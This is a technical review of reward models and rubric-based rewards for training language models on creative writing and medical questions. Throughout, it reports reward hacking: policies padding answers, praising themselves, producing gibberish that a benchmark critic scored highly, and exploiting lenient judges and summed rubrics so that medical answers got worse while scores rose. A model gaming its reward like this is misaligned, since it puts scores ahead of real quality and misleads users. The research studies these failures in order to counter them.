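Eval RM is itself a scalar reward model, the kind that the paper describes as easy to exploit. Exploitation is less of a risk here because no policy was trained on Eval RM's scores, and it did give the gibberish lower scores. But it was trained on older answers to the same 211 requests, so its scores for a new style of writing are extrapolations. The paper reports that the scores correlate strongly with human judgments but gives no figure. The scale also has no natural unit, so the scores alone can't show whether a reader would notice a lead of 0.24.

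People compared some of the models on 166 requests. They judged Writing-R1 better than the model it started from on 47, equal on 106 and worse on 13, which is strong evidence that the training helped. Against the counterpart trained with a scalar reward, Writing-R1 was better on 28, equal on 120 and worse on 18. If the two were equally good, a split of 28 to 18 or wider would occur about 18% of the time, so this result doesn't settle which reward is better.

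Jia and colleagues report no human comparison for Writing-Zero itself. It would be useful to know whether readers prefer it to Qwen3-32B-Instruct, the standard chat version of the same base model. Qwen3-32B-Instruct scored higher on WritingBench (8.64 to 8.29), while Writing-Zero scored higher on the in-house test (3.84 to 3.32).

### The argument for comparing

Wei and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Baidu, adopted a similar method. They argue that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed standard, and that a model's scores may drift. They say comparison is closer to how people judge and removes the effect of some prompts being harder than others. They also expect it to reduce reward hacking, such as padding.

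The argument about hard prompts matters little here because GRPO subtracts the group's average score. If every story about the van loses two points because the prompt is difficult, the advantages don't change. Nor do they change if the scorer is equally generous or strict with the whole group. Comparing drafts helps only if the scorer's strictness varies between drafts for the same prompt.

Their own system didn't rely on comparison to prevent padding either. One model writes five criteria for each prompt, and a judge reads two drafts and names the better one. A draft scores 2 if it beats another draft chosen at random from its group of six, and −2 if it loses. The team then subtracts up to 5 for unsuitable length, because it had seen policies make short texts too long and long texts too short. It also subtracts 5 if the policy fails to outline a long text first, or outlines a short one.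 A long story with no outline therefore scores −3 even if it wins its comparison, which is lower than the −2 for a long story that loses but has an outline. Wei and colleagues call the policy's choice of when to outline an emergent ability, though the penalty and the instructions in the prompt both teach it.

Their judge, trained mainly on the Reddit stories from *LitBench*, reached 80.7% on that benchmark, slightly better than the 78% reached by the Stanford team's best models. The labels are forum upvotes, although the paper calls them expert annotations.

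With this judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100 on WritingBench, and from 73.7 to 80.8 on its literature and art requests. The team generated some of the training prompts with WritingBench's own method, so the policy trained on requests similar to the benchmark's. The team reports no human evaluation of the trained policy's writing. The policy that produced gibberish for Jia and colleagues would score 88.7 on this scale, higher than any model that Wei and colleagues list, including OpenAI's o3 at 85.3, though the two teams may have run the benchmark differently.

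### Distractions and ties

Comparing answers may also make a judge easier to mislead. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on a set of chat answers. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The judge changed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers, but in only 9% when it scored each one separately from 1 to 7. The larger judges, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, were about as easy to sway as those with 3 billion.

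In a second experiment, a program confirmed that both answers followed every formatting instruction, the only thing the judge was supposed to assess, so the right verdict was a tie. Judges that compared the answers called a tie 2% to 7% of the time, while judges that scored each answer separately gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. The comparing judges often picked the more assertive or wordier answer.

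This matters for BRPO because all the drafts in a group come from one policy and may become more alike as training goes on. If two stories about the van are equally good, the judge will still usually score one higher, and the algorithm turns that difference into a full +1 or −1. If the judge favored a confident tone, for example, the policy learns to sound confident.

But these percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. A judge that gave every text a 5 would never change its preference, but it would be useless as a reward. Separate scores are stable partly because their coarse scale hides real differences along with false ones. Tripathi and colleagues point out that on the chat answers they measured changes in preference, not accuracy. Assertiveness is clearly irrelevant to whether an answer has three paragraphs, but tone is part of what readers judge in a story. The researchers tested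 four judges without special training, mostly on texts other than fiction, and trained no policy on the verdicts.

Their experiment also compares two ways of prompting the same language model. Alibaba's scalar model differs because it was trained on comparisons to score one text at a time. The policy's long explanations show that this model can overrate wordiness as badly as any judge that compares drafts.

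Scoring texts one at a time doesn't remove position bias, because when a judge picks a score from a list of descriptions, the order of the list can affect its choice. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open models a five-point scale in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in each place. A judge that ignored the order would choose each place 20% of the time. On a set of human-written stories, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 29.3% of the time and the first 13.9%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 26.4% of the time, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias.

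These small shifts can change which text wins. On sets with several answers per prompt, which did not include the stories, reordering the scale changed the top-scoring answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over a few random orders is a remedy that takes little compute. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders improved agreement with people about two thirds as much as averaging over ten. A scalar reward model has no list of options, so it avoids this problem.

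### A human test with screenwriters' labels

The best human evidence for a judge that compares drafts comes from another Alibaba team. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasoning for the pairs, and the team kept it only where Gemini agreed with the screenwriter whichever continuation came first. About a third of the pairs passed, while random guessing would have passed a quarter. The team used the remaining pairs for reinforcement learning, along with new pairs on which several language models all agreed. The judge therefore learned both the screenwriters' taste and the preferences these models share.

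The judge agreed with screenwriters' labels on 68.3% of 500 other pairs, ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet (62.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0%). A scalar model built on the same language model reached only 54.1%, which is within the margin of error of guessing. This is the reverse of what Jia and colleagues found.

The team then used the judge to train a 72-billion-parameter story writer, with a random reference and rewards of +1 and −1, as in BRPO. Human annotators compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

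| Compared with | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The same model trained on the scalar reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These margins come from human evaluators and are far too wide to be chance. Li and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, replacing the comparing judge with the scalar model and keeping the rest of their training recipe. The full system's stories beat this version's 62.7% of the time.

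But the scalar model in this experiment could barely predict the screenwriters' choices, so any reward that tracked their taste should have beaten it. The result shows that training with an accurate judge produces better stories than training with an inaccurate one, but it doesn't show whether comparing drafts is better than scoring them one at a time. The paper is also unclear about who labelled the scalar model's training data. Its appendix says that language models such as Gemini labelled the preference data for both reward models, while the main text emphasizes the screenwriters' labels. The paper also doesn't say whether the annotators who compared the finished stories were screenwriters. If they were the same people who had labelled the training pairs, their judgments have the weakness that Ziegler and colleagues warned about.

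## Kimi K2, trained to grade its own writing against rubrics

Alibaba used one model to write and another to judge, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave both jobs to Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters and weights that anyone can download. On tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, K2 answers a prompt several times and then compares its answers in pairs against written rubrics. The results become its reward. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the method but doesn't report how often K2's choices match those of readers. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, later tried a similar method on a much smaller model and had people compare the stories.

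### How K2 rewards itself

Moonshot first taught K2 to judge by training it on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. It doesn't say whose preferences these were, but they shaped the critic before K2 graded any of its own work. Reinforcement learning then repeats four steps:

1. K2 writes several answers to a prompt, say four stories about the van.
2. Acting as critic, K2 compares the stories in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
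3. The ranking becomes a reward for each story. Moonshot gives no formula for this step.
4. The algorithm makes stories with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In the last step, the algorithm minimises a squared error for each answer:

$$\left(r - \bar{r} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that wrote the answers. The error is zero when the answer has become $\exp((r-\bar{r})/\tau)$ times as likely as before. If a story's reward is 0.2 above average and $\tau$ is 0.1, the target is to make the story 7.4 times as likely. This restrains each update but not the total distance from the starting model, which Ziegler and colleagues penalized with a KL term. K2 can therefore move a long way over many updates.

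Moonshot also sets a token limit for each type of task. The algorithm cuts off and penalises longer answers, so padding can raise the reward only up to that limit. K2 keeps training on hand-picked examples of good answers as well. For creative writing, Moonshot starts with a high sampling temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often, and lowers it later. The high starting temperature gives the critic more varied drafts to choose from early in training.

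### What the rubrics ask for

Three core rubrics describe the values Moonshot wants in its assistant. "Clarity and Relevance" favours short answers without unnecessary detail. "Conversational Fluency and Engagement" covers natural dialogue, useful observations and a suitable tone. "Objective and Grounded Interaction" rules out flattery and remarks about how odd the user's request is.

Moonshot wrote a second set, the prescriptive rubrics, to stop reward hacking, and published two of them. An answer "must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question", and it must not contain a sentence that "explains why the response is good". The second rule forbids the self-praise that Alibaba's scalar-trained policies had learned. The rule is workable because anyone can recognise self-praise, whereas a rule against endings that only sound profound would be much harder to write.

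Moonshot's data team writes the third set of rubrics for particular kinds of instruction, and the company hasn't published it. If K2 has criteria for dialogue, imagery or endings, they are probably in this set, because the published rubrics describe a good chat assistant. A grader applying the rule about unnecessary detail to the van story might even mark it down for the radio that comes on at full volume.

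Some rubrics are mandatory, but K2 may weigh the rest against what Moonshot calls its "internal priors", meaning the preferences it already has. Bai and colleagues wrote principles so that people could read the aims of training, but someone who reads some of K2's rubrics may still not know how much they affect a verdict.

Moonshot concedes that the critic may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, so K2 may overstate its certainty. The company blames the rubrics, which penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single direct answer. Neither of the two printed rules mentions hedging, so either K2 must apply them broadly or Moonshot has others that it didn't print. Comparing answers in pairs could strengthen the bias towards confident answers, since the pairwise judges tested by Tripathi and colleagues often chose the more assertive of two equally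 correct answers.

### Whether maths can train a critic of prose

K2's critic keeps learning while the policy trains. The policy answers problems that a program can check, and the results update the critic. Moonshot's Kimi website describes this as using verifiable rewards to better estimate rewards that can't be verified.

There are two reasons to expect some benefit. First, a fixed critic has to judge text that looks less and less like its training data, while K2's critic is regularly trained on answers from the latest policy. Second, judging a story partly involves checking for contradictions, much like checking a proof. If a character is dead on the first page and drives a van on the third, a critic that has learned to look for contradictions should detect the error.

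But a maths check only separates right from wrong. It can't show the critic which of two coherent stories is better, and the fresh text the critic learns from consists of solutions, not stories. Models that reason well have also struggled to predict which writing readers prefer. Neither OpenAI's o3 nor Kimi K2.6, a later Moonshot model, clearly beat guessing on pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. K2.6 may differ from the critic that Moonshot trains with, and the benchmark reflects its annotators' particular tastes. Still, the results suggest that training on maths does little, if anything, to improve a critic's judgement of writing. Moonshot could measure the effect by training one critic with the updates and one without, then testing both on stories that people had compared, but it reports no such experiment.

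### Who judged K2's writing

K2 won 85.0% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which language models judge the responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash came next with 72.8%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 68.5%. But on the benchmark's hard prompts, K2 won 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%, although Moonshot calls both of K2's results state of the art.

The human evidence is less specific to writing. K2 came fifth on a public leaderboard in July 2025, after more than 3,000 blind votes, but voters could submit any kind of prompt. On Moonshot's own set of Chinese requests, K2 beat three rival models in 60% to 65% of comparisons. Moonshot doesn't say who or what judged the comparisons, and the set isn't limited to creative writing.

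None of these tests compares K2 with a version trained without self-critique, so its strong creative-writing score could be due as much to its pretraining data or the hand-picked examples as to self-critique.

In a LessWrong post titled *kimi k2*, John Pressman remarks that language models usually avoid specific names and places, while K2 writes with the rich detail of histories and memoirs. The poster agrees but complains that K2 makes things up all the time. The published rubrics don't explain K2's detailed style, since the first one calls for less detail.

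Moonshot kept rubric-based judging for Kimi K2.5 and used it more widely. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), generative reward models also assess coding agents, search agents and the look of the model's output. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task to make reward hacking harder. The report's description of these judges doesn't mention K2.5 grading its own answers or any updates from checkable tasks, and none of the benchmarks in its main evaluation tests creative writing. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot trained nine separate teacher models and combined their skills in one model, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. That account doesn't mention self-critique, so it's unclear from it whether Moonshot still uses the method.

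### The case that judging is easier than writing

Self-critique can improve a model only if the model can recognise better writing than it usually produces. Motwani and colleagues, at Oxford and Microsoft Research, argue that this is likely because a writer has to find a good story among an enormous number of possible texts, while a judge only has to rank the texts it is given. They also point to computer science, where many problems seem far harder to solve than to check.

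The generation-verification gap is the average quality of the story a model picks from $N$ of its own, minus the average quality of one picked at random. In the experiment to measure it, small Qwen3 models wrote $N$ stories for a prompt and chose a winner by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2 then compared the winner with other stories for the same prompt. The chosen stories won more than half the time even at $N = 2$. The advantage grew with $N$, and the 8-billion-parameter model had a larger gap than the 4-billion one.

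A judge only has to beat chance to produce a positive gap. Suppose two drafts differ in quality by $\Delta$. Choosing at random gives the midpoint of their qualities on average, and a perfect judge gains $\Delta/2$ over that. A judge that is right with probability $p$ gains $(2p-1)\Delta/2$. A judge as accurate as Alibaba's comparing judge (57.5%) therefore gains 15% of what a perfect judge would.

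The comparison with computer science is also weak, because a program can check a solution exactly, but not the quality of a story. People who can't write a novel can still tell which of two they enjoyed more, but a language model has to predict somebody else's enjoyment. The experiment measures quality by GPT-5.2's preferences, which matched human annotators' choices little better than chance in Chen and colleagues' test. It shows that small models can predict those preferences, which might only mean that language models have similar preferences.

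### Adding one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues used the gap to train Qwen3-4B. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so unlike K2's critic, it never changes. For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories, and the judge compares every pair under one criterion, such as whether the plot has a clear structure. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats.

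Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion always has half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. Suppose three criteria are active, and a story beats five of its seven rivals on the first, three on the second and six on the newest. Its reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{3}{7} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7} = \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71$$

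The method is expensive. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require at least 364 verdicts per prompt.

The team chose the 100-step interval after training models on only one criterion. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell, which is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues described. Adding a criterion changes the target before quality starts to fall. The last criterion is added at step 1,200, but the reported training curve ends at about step 1,300, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens once the rubric stops changing.

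Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and untrained models. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of pairs, so on average, two annotators agreed on about 80%, more often than the trained labellers in OpenAI's summary project. This is good evidence that a model can improve its fiction by judging itself, without a stronger teacher. The judge still reflected outside taste, because Qwen3-4B had already learned to follow instructions and the researchers chose the criteria.

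People judged the trained model only against the untrained one, so their judgments don't confirm that comparisons or the gradual curriculum caused the improvement. The evidence for those causes comes from GPT-5.2's judgments. The table's first two columns show win rates against the untrained model, and the last shows a score out of 100, where the untrained model got 77.0.

| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing V3 | LechMazur |
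|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, scored singly | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| All criteria at once, compared in pairs | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Criteria added gradually, scored singly | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Criteria added gradually, compared in pairs | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

This is the controlled test that Jia and colleagues lacked. With the same criteria and schedule, comparing stories beat scoring them one at a time in all six cases. It is much less clear whether the curriculum helped. With pairwise comparisons, it raised scores by 4.3 points on FictionBench and 1.1 on Creative Writing V3, but lowered them by 1.1 on LechMazur. FictionBench uses only 40 pairs of stories per evaluation, each judged seven times, so a difference of four points could easily be due to chance.

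The curriculum looks better on Creative Writing V3's Elo rating, which summarises many comparisons in one number. The model scored 1,577 with the curriculum and 1,195 without it. But a run with the criteria in another order scored 1,638, even though it won only 51.4% of its comparisons with the untrained model. The evaluation is too inconsistent to show whether the curriculum helps.

On health questions, scoring answers one at a time did almost as well as comparing them (a gain of 13.4%, compared with 14.6%). Motwani and colleagues suggest that some criteria, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, are easy to score without comparing answers. Comparison seems to help more when a criterion is a matter of taste.

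### A judge's preference for its own text

The main objection to self-grading is that a model may reward its own habits. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that language models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to get better or worse at recognising their own text, this preference grew or shrank in proportion.

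Later work questions how much of this is bias. A strong model should prefer its own answers to those of a much weaker one, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier measurements for mixing such justified choices with unjustified ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) notes that many studies used the same models as judges and as writers, so each judge compared its own answers with those of a different set of models.

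A general preference for their own writing would do no direct harm to K2 and Qwen3-4B, because every story in a group comes from the same policy and the bonus would cancel out. But if a judge prefers text in which it recognises its own style, the van story with the most typical phrasing would win, and training would make that phrasing more common. The 2024 experiment makes this plausible but didn't test it on drafts by a single model.

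Such a drift wouldn't show up in the rewards. When a reward is the share of rivals beaten, the group's average is always one half, whether the stories are improving or all picking up the same tic. Updating K2's critic with maths results wouldn't correct the drift either, because a stock phrase doesn't make an answer wrong. Outside readers can catch it, though. The annotators' 70.5% preference for the trained Qwen3-4B means that any such habits didn't outweigh the improvements, at least for readers comparing two stories at a time. Someone who read 50 stories by the same model might notice repetition that isn't visible in a single pair.

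## Rubrics as rewards, and how models exploit them

Kimi K2 and Qwen3-4B compared their own drafts in pairs under a rubric. A more common method scores each draft alone. A judge checks the draft against every criterion, and a program adds up the marks. This takes little compute, and a developer can see which criteria a draft failed. But adding up marks lets a policy make up for a broken story with details that are easy to supply. On medical questions, this kind of training has made answers much worse by physicians' criteria while the rubric score rose. On writing, it has so far raised most scores, although most of those scores came from language models.

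### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which investigates how rubric rewards go wrong, gives the usual formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge decides that the draft meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. A criterion that describes a fault, such as "the text praises itself", has a negative weight, so meeting it lowers the total. A program keeps the result between 0 and 1.

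Suppose the rubric for the van story has ten criteria of equal weight. Six concern the story, including "the ending follows from the story". The other four concern its surface: it has a title, runs to about 300 words, gives a price and contains a line of dialogue. One draft scores 0.9, failing only the criterion about the ending because the brother turns up alive in the last sentence. Another meets all six story criteria but scores 0.7 because it has no title, runs long and never mentions a price. GRPO would teach the policy to write more like the first draft, despite its ending.

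The ranking reverses if each group of criteria counts only when a draft meets every criterion in it. The draft with the broken ending then scores 0.4, for its surface alone, and the other draft scores 0.6, for its story alone.

### How Writer-R1 gets its rubrics

Training a model this way takes thousands of rubrics, so developers usually have a language model write them. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, started with 6,000 writing prompts and used Qwen3-32B to turn them into 19,000 new ones. The same model then built a rubric for each prompt in three stages:

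1. It proposed 15 to 20 qualities on which to judge a text for this prompt. At least half had to be specific to the prompt.
2. It merged the qualities that overlapped and dropped the marginal ones, aiming to keep 5 to 8. Without this stage, a quality listed under two names would count twice.
3. For each remaining quality, it described 5 to 8 levels, from clear failure to full success. Each level covers two marks (1–2, 3–4 and so on), so the top mark is between 10 and 16.

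During training, Qwen3-32B also marks the drafts. A draft's reward is its total marks divided by the total available. If the van story's rubric has five qualities worth up to 16, 12, 10, 10 and 10 marks, and a draft gets 12, 9, 7, 8 and 9, its reward is 45/58, or 0.78.

A quality with eight levels therefore counts 1.6 times as much as one with five. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the top marks act as weights, but they don't instruct the model to give important qualities more levels, so each quality's weight depends on how many levels the model happened to give it.

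When the scoring call fails, or the judge's reply contains no valid marks, the program gives the draft a reward of 0.4. A working judge would give a very bad draft less than this, so a policy could raise its reward by writing text that confuses the judge. A good draft would normally get far more than 0.4, so a failure also distorts the advantages. Suppose seven drafts score from 0.82 to 0.88 in steps of 0.01, and scoring fails for the eighth. The eighth gets an advantage of −2.6, and the other seven all get positive advantages, from 0.18 to 0.58. Without the failure, the seven would have ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, and training would have discouraged the lowest-scoring ones.

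If only some of the marks are invalid, the program leaves them out of both totals, so losing a low mark raises the reward. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often scoring fails. If failures are common, dropping the affected draft from its group would be safer than giving it an arbitrary reward.

### What Writer-R1 gained

Unusually, the policy receives the rubric along with the prompt. After training, a small model, RubricGen-4B, generates a rubric for each new request, so the user doesn't have to supply one.

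The team used the rubrics twice in training. First, Qwen3-32B wrote five answers to each of 15,000 prompts, and the policy learned to imitate the answer with the highest rubric score for each prompt. The team then used the remaining 4,000 or so prompts for reinforcement learning, with the rubric score as the reward. The table shows what each stage added for Qwen3-4B, as scored from 0 to 1 by WritingBench's own critic.

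| Training | WritingBench | Its literature and art requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation, rubrics written in one step | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Imitation, rubrics written in three stages | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (Writer-R1-4B) | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Reinforcement learning added 0.047 to the overall score, about a quarter of the total gain of 0.182. The rest came from the imitation stage, where the rubric selects good examples and specifies what the policy should aim for but is not used as a reward. The three-stage rubrics did much better than rubrics written in one step, which did not improve on imitation without rubrics.

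The comparison lacks a run with a three-stage rubric in the untrained model's prompt, and the rubric alone might have helped a good deal. On medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues found that an untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.25 when given only the question and 0.75 when also given the rubric. The effect on Writer-R1 should be smaller, because WritingBench grades with its own criteria, while the medical model was given the same criteria the judges used.

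The scores from WritingBench's critic are doubtful, since it gave the highest score in Jia and colleagues' comparison to a policy that sometimes wrote gibberish. Zhao and colleagues therefore also had the texts marked by four general language models and by four human experts, who didn't know which model had written each text. The experts' average mark rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an 8-billion-parameter version.

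This is more human evidence than most work on rubric rewards offers. But the experts marked the texts using the benchmark's criteria and scale, and nobody asked them which text they would rather read. Their marks confirm that the trained models meet written criteria better, which is close to what the team trained them to do. The paper doesn't report the experts' professions or how much they agreed.

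The other judges also rated the smaller model's literary writing less favorably than the critic did. On literature and art, the critic scored Writer-R1-4B above LongWriter-Zero-32B, a much larger model trained to write long texts, by 0.84 to 0.79. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored Writer-R1-4B lower than LongWriter-Zero-32B (0.651 to 0.682), as did GLM-5.1 (0.480 to 0.529), and Kimi K2 scored the two almost equally. All of these judges scored the 8-billion-parameter version above LongWriter-Zero-32B.

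### Lenient judges

A rubric reward can mislead a policy when the judge credits criteria that the text doesn't meet, or when the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI examined both problems in medicine and science, but they didn't test creative writing.

The researchers trained the same model with two different judges. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, whose growing errors on medical questions were described earlier. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel of three stronger models on 92% of medical criteria before training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and counted those that all three panel models rejected.

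With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the team repeated the medical run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again rose by about 25 points.

The reward from the weak judge kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The team also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

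A language model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 35%, it assumed something that the text didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. With the van story, for example, a judge might credit "the ending is surprising and follows from the story" only because the ending is surprising. It might decide that the story shows the woman's grief, assuming that anyone selling a dead brother's van must be grieving. Or it might credit "the radio brings back a particular memory" because the story mentions a radio and memories.

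The two judges made almost the same mix of errors, although the weak one made about seven times as many. A better judge should therefore reduce this kind of exploitation but not eliminate it. Limiting each criterion to one requirement should also help, because judges could then no longer mark a two-part criterion as met when a response satisfies only half of it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, the two probabilities converge. With the weak judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward did not reveal the problem. A developer could use this measure to decide when to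 stop training. It can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out, because it measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric.

### Incomplete rubrics

A stricter judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. To test this, the Scale AI team used the strong judge to train a policy on medical questions, then compared its answers with the untrained model's. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

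They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a warning to see a doctor, and less than 9% to things it should avoid. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first kind and fell slightly on the second. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric can list what should be present, but it's much harder to list every way an answer can be bloated, misleading or beside the point.

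HealthBench puts more weight on faults, about 22%. On its questions, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the team's own questions. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the two sets of questions differ in other ways. The judges without a rubric were also not entirely neutral, because their instructions told them to rate conciseness and relevance and to pay special attention to false claims. Medical and science experts had checked how well the panel applied single criteria, but not its overall preferences.

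The same imbalance would be hard to avoid in fiction. Rubric writers can require dialogue, a sensory detail and a change of mood, but they can't list everything that makes a story lifeless. Kimi K2's rules against flattery and self-praise work because Moonshot had already seen those faults.

### Why a sum makes it worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the adding up as well as the criteria. The researchers trained separate policies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, starting from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They scored the medical policies on HealthBench twice, once with detailed rubrics similar to those used in training and once with a shorter set of physicians' criteria that they had kept out of training. The smaller model's score on the detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On the physicians' criteria, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. (A language model applied both sets. On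 these criteria it agreed with individual physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another.)

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that advice to seek emergency care shouldn't be so wordy or unclear that it distracts the user.

The researchers could see the cause before any training. They made small changes to the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded the effect on the reward, out of 100:

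- Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points.
- Recommending a needless and risky test made almost no difference.
- Deleting the most important piece of advice cost only 0.9 points.

A policy that dropped the key advice and named one more item would therefore score higher. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward however hard it is to meet, so the easiest ones give the most reward for the effort.

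The most convincing evidence comes from runs that kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria counted toward the reward. Adding them up gave a score of 26.0 on the physicians' criteria. Counting related criteria only as a group gave 34.9, and having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall mark gave 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter helped very little (27.1). A strong KL penalty brought the score back to 49.3, but mainly because the policy had learned little. Its score on the detailed rubrics reached only 28.4.

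### ProRubric's grouped criteria

The researchers' own method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups before training. The model rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a sentence about what would make the answer fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then passes or fails each paragraph as a whole. In symbols, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

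where $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A single zero cancels the whole group.

This method rewards the policy far more for meeting the last missing criterion than for meeting the first few. Suppose the policy meets each of the van story's other five story criteria 90% of the time, independently of one another. Raising its chance of a sound ending by ten percentage points then adds 0.035 to the expected reward, compared with 0.01 under the sum. If it meets each of the other five only half the time, the same improvement adds 0.002.

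Putting too many criteria in one group can therefore stall training. When an entire medical checklist formed one group, all eight rollouts got the same reward for about two thirds of prompts, and those prompts gave GRPO no training signal.

In medicine, ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. This was well above the 26.0 from training on the sum, but no better than training on one overall mark and far below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so extra material still raises the reward, and its answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

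### Writing did not collapse

For writing, training on the plain sum had the opposite result. Two language models compared answers from the trained and untrained policies without seeing any rubric. The table shows how often they preferred the untrained policy, excluding ties and pairs where the judge changed its choice when the answers were swapped.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
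| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The trained policies also scored higher on WritingBench and on Creative-v3, a benchmark from Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench project that Motwani and colleagues also used. Here the researchers used only the part of Creative-v3 in which a judge scores each text against a rubric, and left out the Elo rating. They replaced the usual judge on both benchmarks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is probably why Qwen3-4B starts at 49.2 on WritingBench here but at 68.1 (on the same scale) in Zhao and colleagues' table.

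| Benchmark and model | Untrained | Imitation | Summed rubric | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench, 4B | 49.2 | 63.9 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
| WritingBench, 8B | 53.9 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Creative-v3, 4B | 27.9 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 37.7 |
| Creative-v3, 8B | 36.0 | 43.8 | 38.9 | 43.1 |

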